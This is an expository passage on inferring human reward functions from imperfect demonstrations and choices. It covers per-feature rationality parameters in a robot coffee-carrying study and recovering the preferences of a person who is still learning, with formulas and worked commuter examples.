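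The noise can also vary between the things a person cares about. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider someone who guides a robot arm to show it how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright and pays no attention to how close it passes to a laptop. The model gives every feature i its own rationality parameter, so that the probability of a demonstrated path is proportional to

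exp(Σ βᵢθᵢfᵢ)

where θᵢ is how much the person values feature i and fᵢ is the amount of it along the path. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the path. Someone who doesn't care about the laptop (θᵢ = 0) therefore behaves exactly like someone who cares but isn't paying attention (βᵢ = 0).

Features that a person is controlling vary little between demonstrations, so large variation in a feature suggests that the person neglected it. The proposed solution is for the robot to name that feature and request new demonstrations that take it into account. The method then gives the feature a low β in the original demonstrations and a high β in the new ones.

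Twelve people tried this with a real robot arm. Before giving new demonstrations, they received no guidance, watched the robot carry out its current plan, or heard which feature it was uncertain about. Naming the feature improved the inferred reward function by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the other two conditions made it worse by 0.018 and 0.016. Most of this small advantage came from the change in β. Without that change, the demonstrations people gave after hearing the feature named made the inferred reward function worse by 0.017. With the same change in all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer statistically significant.

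The experimenters always named the feature that the first demonstrations had neglected, so the study doesn't show what happens when the robot picks the wrong feature. In that case, the method would give little weight to demonstrations that were already informative. Merker and colleagues also told the participants that all four features of the task mattered, so the study couldn't test whether the method can detect when someone really is indifferent to a feature.

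### When the chooser is still learning

Some deviations are consistent at first but disappear as the person learns what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who tries many kinds of film before settling on thrillers. An observer who treats every choice as equally informed will mistake the early experiments for preferences.

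They study two assumptions about how such a person improves. The weaker one is that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that their average regret per choice shrinks towards zero. Regret is the total reward they would have received by always choosing the best option, minus what they actually received.

The observer can then find a nearly optimal option just by copying the person's previous choice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the person's regret after T choices is at most √T, the observer's total loss is at most 1 + √T. The average loss per choice is therefore at most 0.11 after 100 choices and about 0.01 after 10,000.

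But the observer can't learn how the other options compare. Suppose the commuter takes the train every day from the start. She has no regret if the train is the best option or if every option is equally good, so the trivial utility function, which rates all options the same, also fits her behaviour. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use a case like this to prove that no method can recover a no-regret learner's full reward function in general.

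The stronger assumption is that the person follows the softmax formula with a known β, using estimates of the rewards that approach the true values. In the simplest case, where choices don't affect later options, the observer can estimate the reward of option a from how often the person has chosen it:

R(a) = (1/β)(ln(frequency of a) − average of ln(frequency) over all options) + a constant

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the average error of this estimate shrinks towards zero, provided that no option becomes too rare. The guarantee applies only after the person has tried every option. They extend the guarantee to problems with many states, but there it gives little weight to states that the person rarely visits.

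Early mistakes can affect the estimate for a long time. Suppose a new tram is worth 0.2 more to the commuter than the bus, but for the first 20 mornings she believes it is worth 0.2 less. If β is 10, she takes the tram on about 12 percent of those mornings and 88 percent of later mornings. The formula typically estimates the tram's advantage as zero after 40 mornings, 0.14 after 200 and 0.19 after 2,000.

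Both guarantees fail if she never learns. After a bad first ride, she might avoid the tram for most of the year and never discover that it would suit her better than the bus. The observer would then become increasingly confident that the tram is worth 0.2 less to her than the bus.
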